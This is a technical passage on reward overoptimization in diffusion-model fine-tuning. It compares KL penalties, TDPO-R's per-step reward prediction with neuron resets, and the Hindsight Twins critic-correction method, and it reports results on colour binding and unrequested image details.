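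The defences so far change the score. A KL penalty, as in DPOK, keeps the score the same but discourages the generator from moving away from its original behaviour. It addresses the failures that appear when a generator moves far from ordinary images, such as strange textures or a collapse into one kind of picture.

Let β be the strength of the penalty. If training fully maximizes the average score minus β times the KL, the new probability of each image is proportional to

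original probability × exp(score / β).

This shows what the penalty does to binding. Suppose 30% of the original images are correct, the other 70% have swapped colours, and all images of a kind get the same score:

| The judge gives | Correct after training, β = 0.05 | Correct after training, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct images 0.1 more | 76% | 34% |
| Both the same score | 30% | 30% |
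| Swapped images 0.1 more | 5% | 26% |

The stronger penalty prevents most of the harm from a bad judge and most of the benefit from a good one. If the judge gives both kinds of image the same score, no value of β changes the share of correct images. A penalty limits how far optimization moves from the original generator, but it can't make the judge detect binding errors.

This fits Zhang and Liu's results for Flow-GRPO, where removing the penalty barely changed how often images correctly showed two objects in different colours. The reward could already detect wrong colours, so the penalty had little to prevent.

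*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents TDPO-R, which changes the training procedure instead. DDPO rewards every denoising step equally, but TDPO-R adds a small network that predicts the final score from the half-finished image. The reward at each step is the actual final score minus this prediction, and TDPO-R updates the generator's weights after each step.

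The small network can itself overfit the first images of training and keep steering the generator by them. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify its neurons as active or dormant by their average activation, and give the active ones new starting weights at regular intervals. In their tests, resetting either the dormant neurons or all neurons made overoptimization worse. They hypothesize that dormant neurons limit how closely the network can fit an imperfect reward.

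The TDPO-R paper measures overoptimization by plotting the training score against the score from a second judge. When the model was trained on Aesthetic Score, its ImageReward score held up better with TDPO-R than with DDPO or a KL penalty. One of the other two comparisons used Human Preference Score v2 for training and PickScore for evaluation, and the other swapped them. Both judges are based on CLIP, so these tests are less informative about errors that CLIP-based judges share. The comparison with the KL penalty used animal names as prompts, which contain no attributes to bind.

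### Keeping the correction and discarding the rest

Li and colleagues' training method, Hindsight Twins (HinT), limits which changes the generator learns from written feedback. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. A multimodal model, the critic, identifies the error and writes a more explicit prompt, but it also adds unrequested details, such as a mossy log and a sunset. A generator trained to behave as if it had received the longer prompt learns to add these details as well as to show the right number of monkeys.

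HinT has the critic write the longer prompt with a gap where the error was. A program fills the gap once with the right phrase, "four brown monkeys", and once with what the image shows, "three brown monkeys". It adds noise to the image and calculates the generator's predicted velocity v for each prompt. The training target is

v(user's prompt) + 2λt · [ v(longer prompt, right number) − v(longer prompt, wrong number) ],

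where t is the noise level and λ sets the strength of the correction. The sunset is in both longer prompts, so its effect largely cancels out. The factor t gives more weight to noisy images, where the layout is still forming. If the critic accepts an image, the target is simply v(user's prompt) from the generator as it was at the start of the round, which keeps its behaviour stable.

To test this, Li and colleagues told the critic to mention sunset light in every longer prompt. InternVL3.5 then checked the images of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for it:

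| Training method | Soft-TIFA, whole prompt | Images with sunset light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Full longer prompt as target | 19.4 | 82.1% |
| HinT | 30.2 | 2.4% |

Soft-TIFA has no questions about lighting, so it can't detect this kind of change even when a held-out model answers the questions. Li and colleagues found the change by asking a question that isn't in the benchmark. In a test of binding, the equivalent would be to ask about the colours of objects whose colour the prompt doesn't specify.

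HinT also tolerated random mistakes by the critic. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the critiques with critiques of other images, the score after training fell only from 30.9 to 30.4, and with half replaced it was 28.4. But if the critic has a systematic blind spot, such as accepting every blue cube beside a red sphere as correct, HinT treats those images as successes and trains the generator to keep making them.
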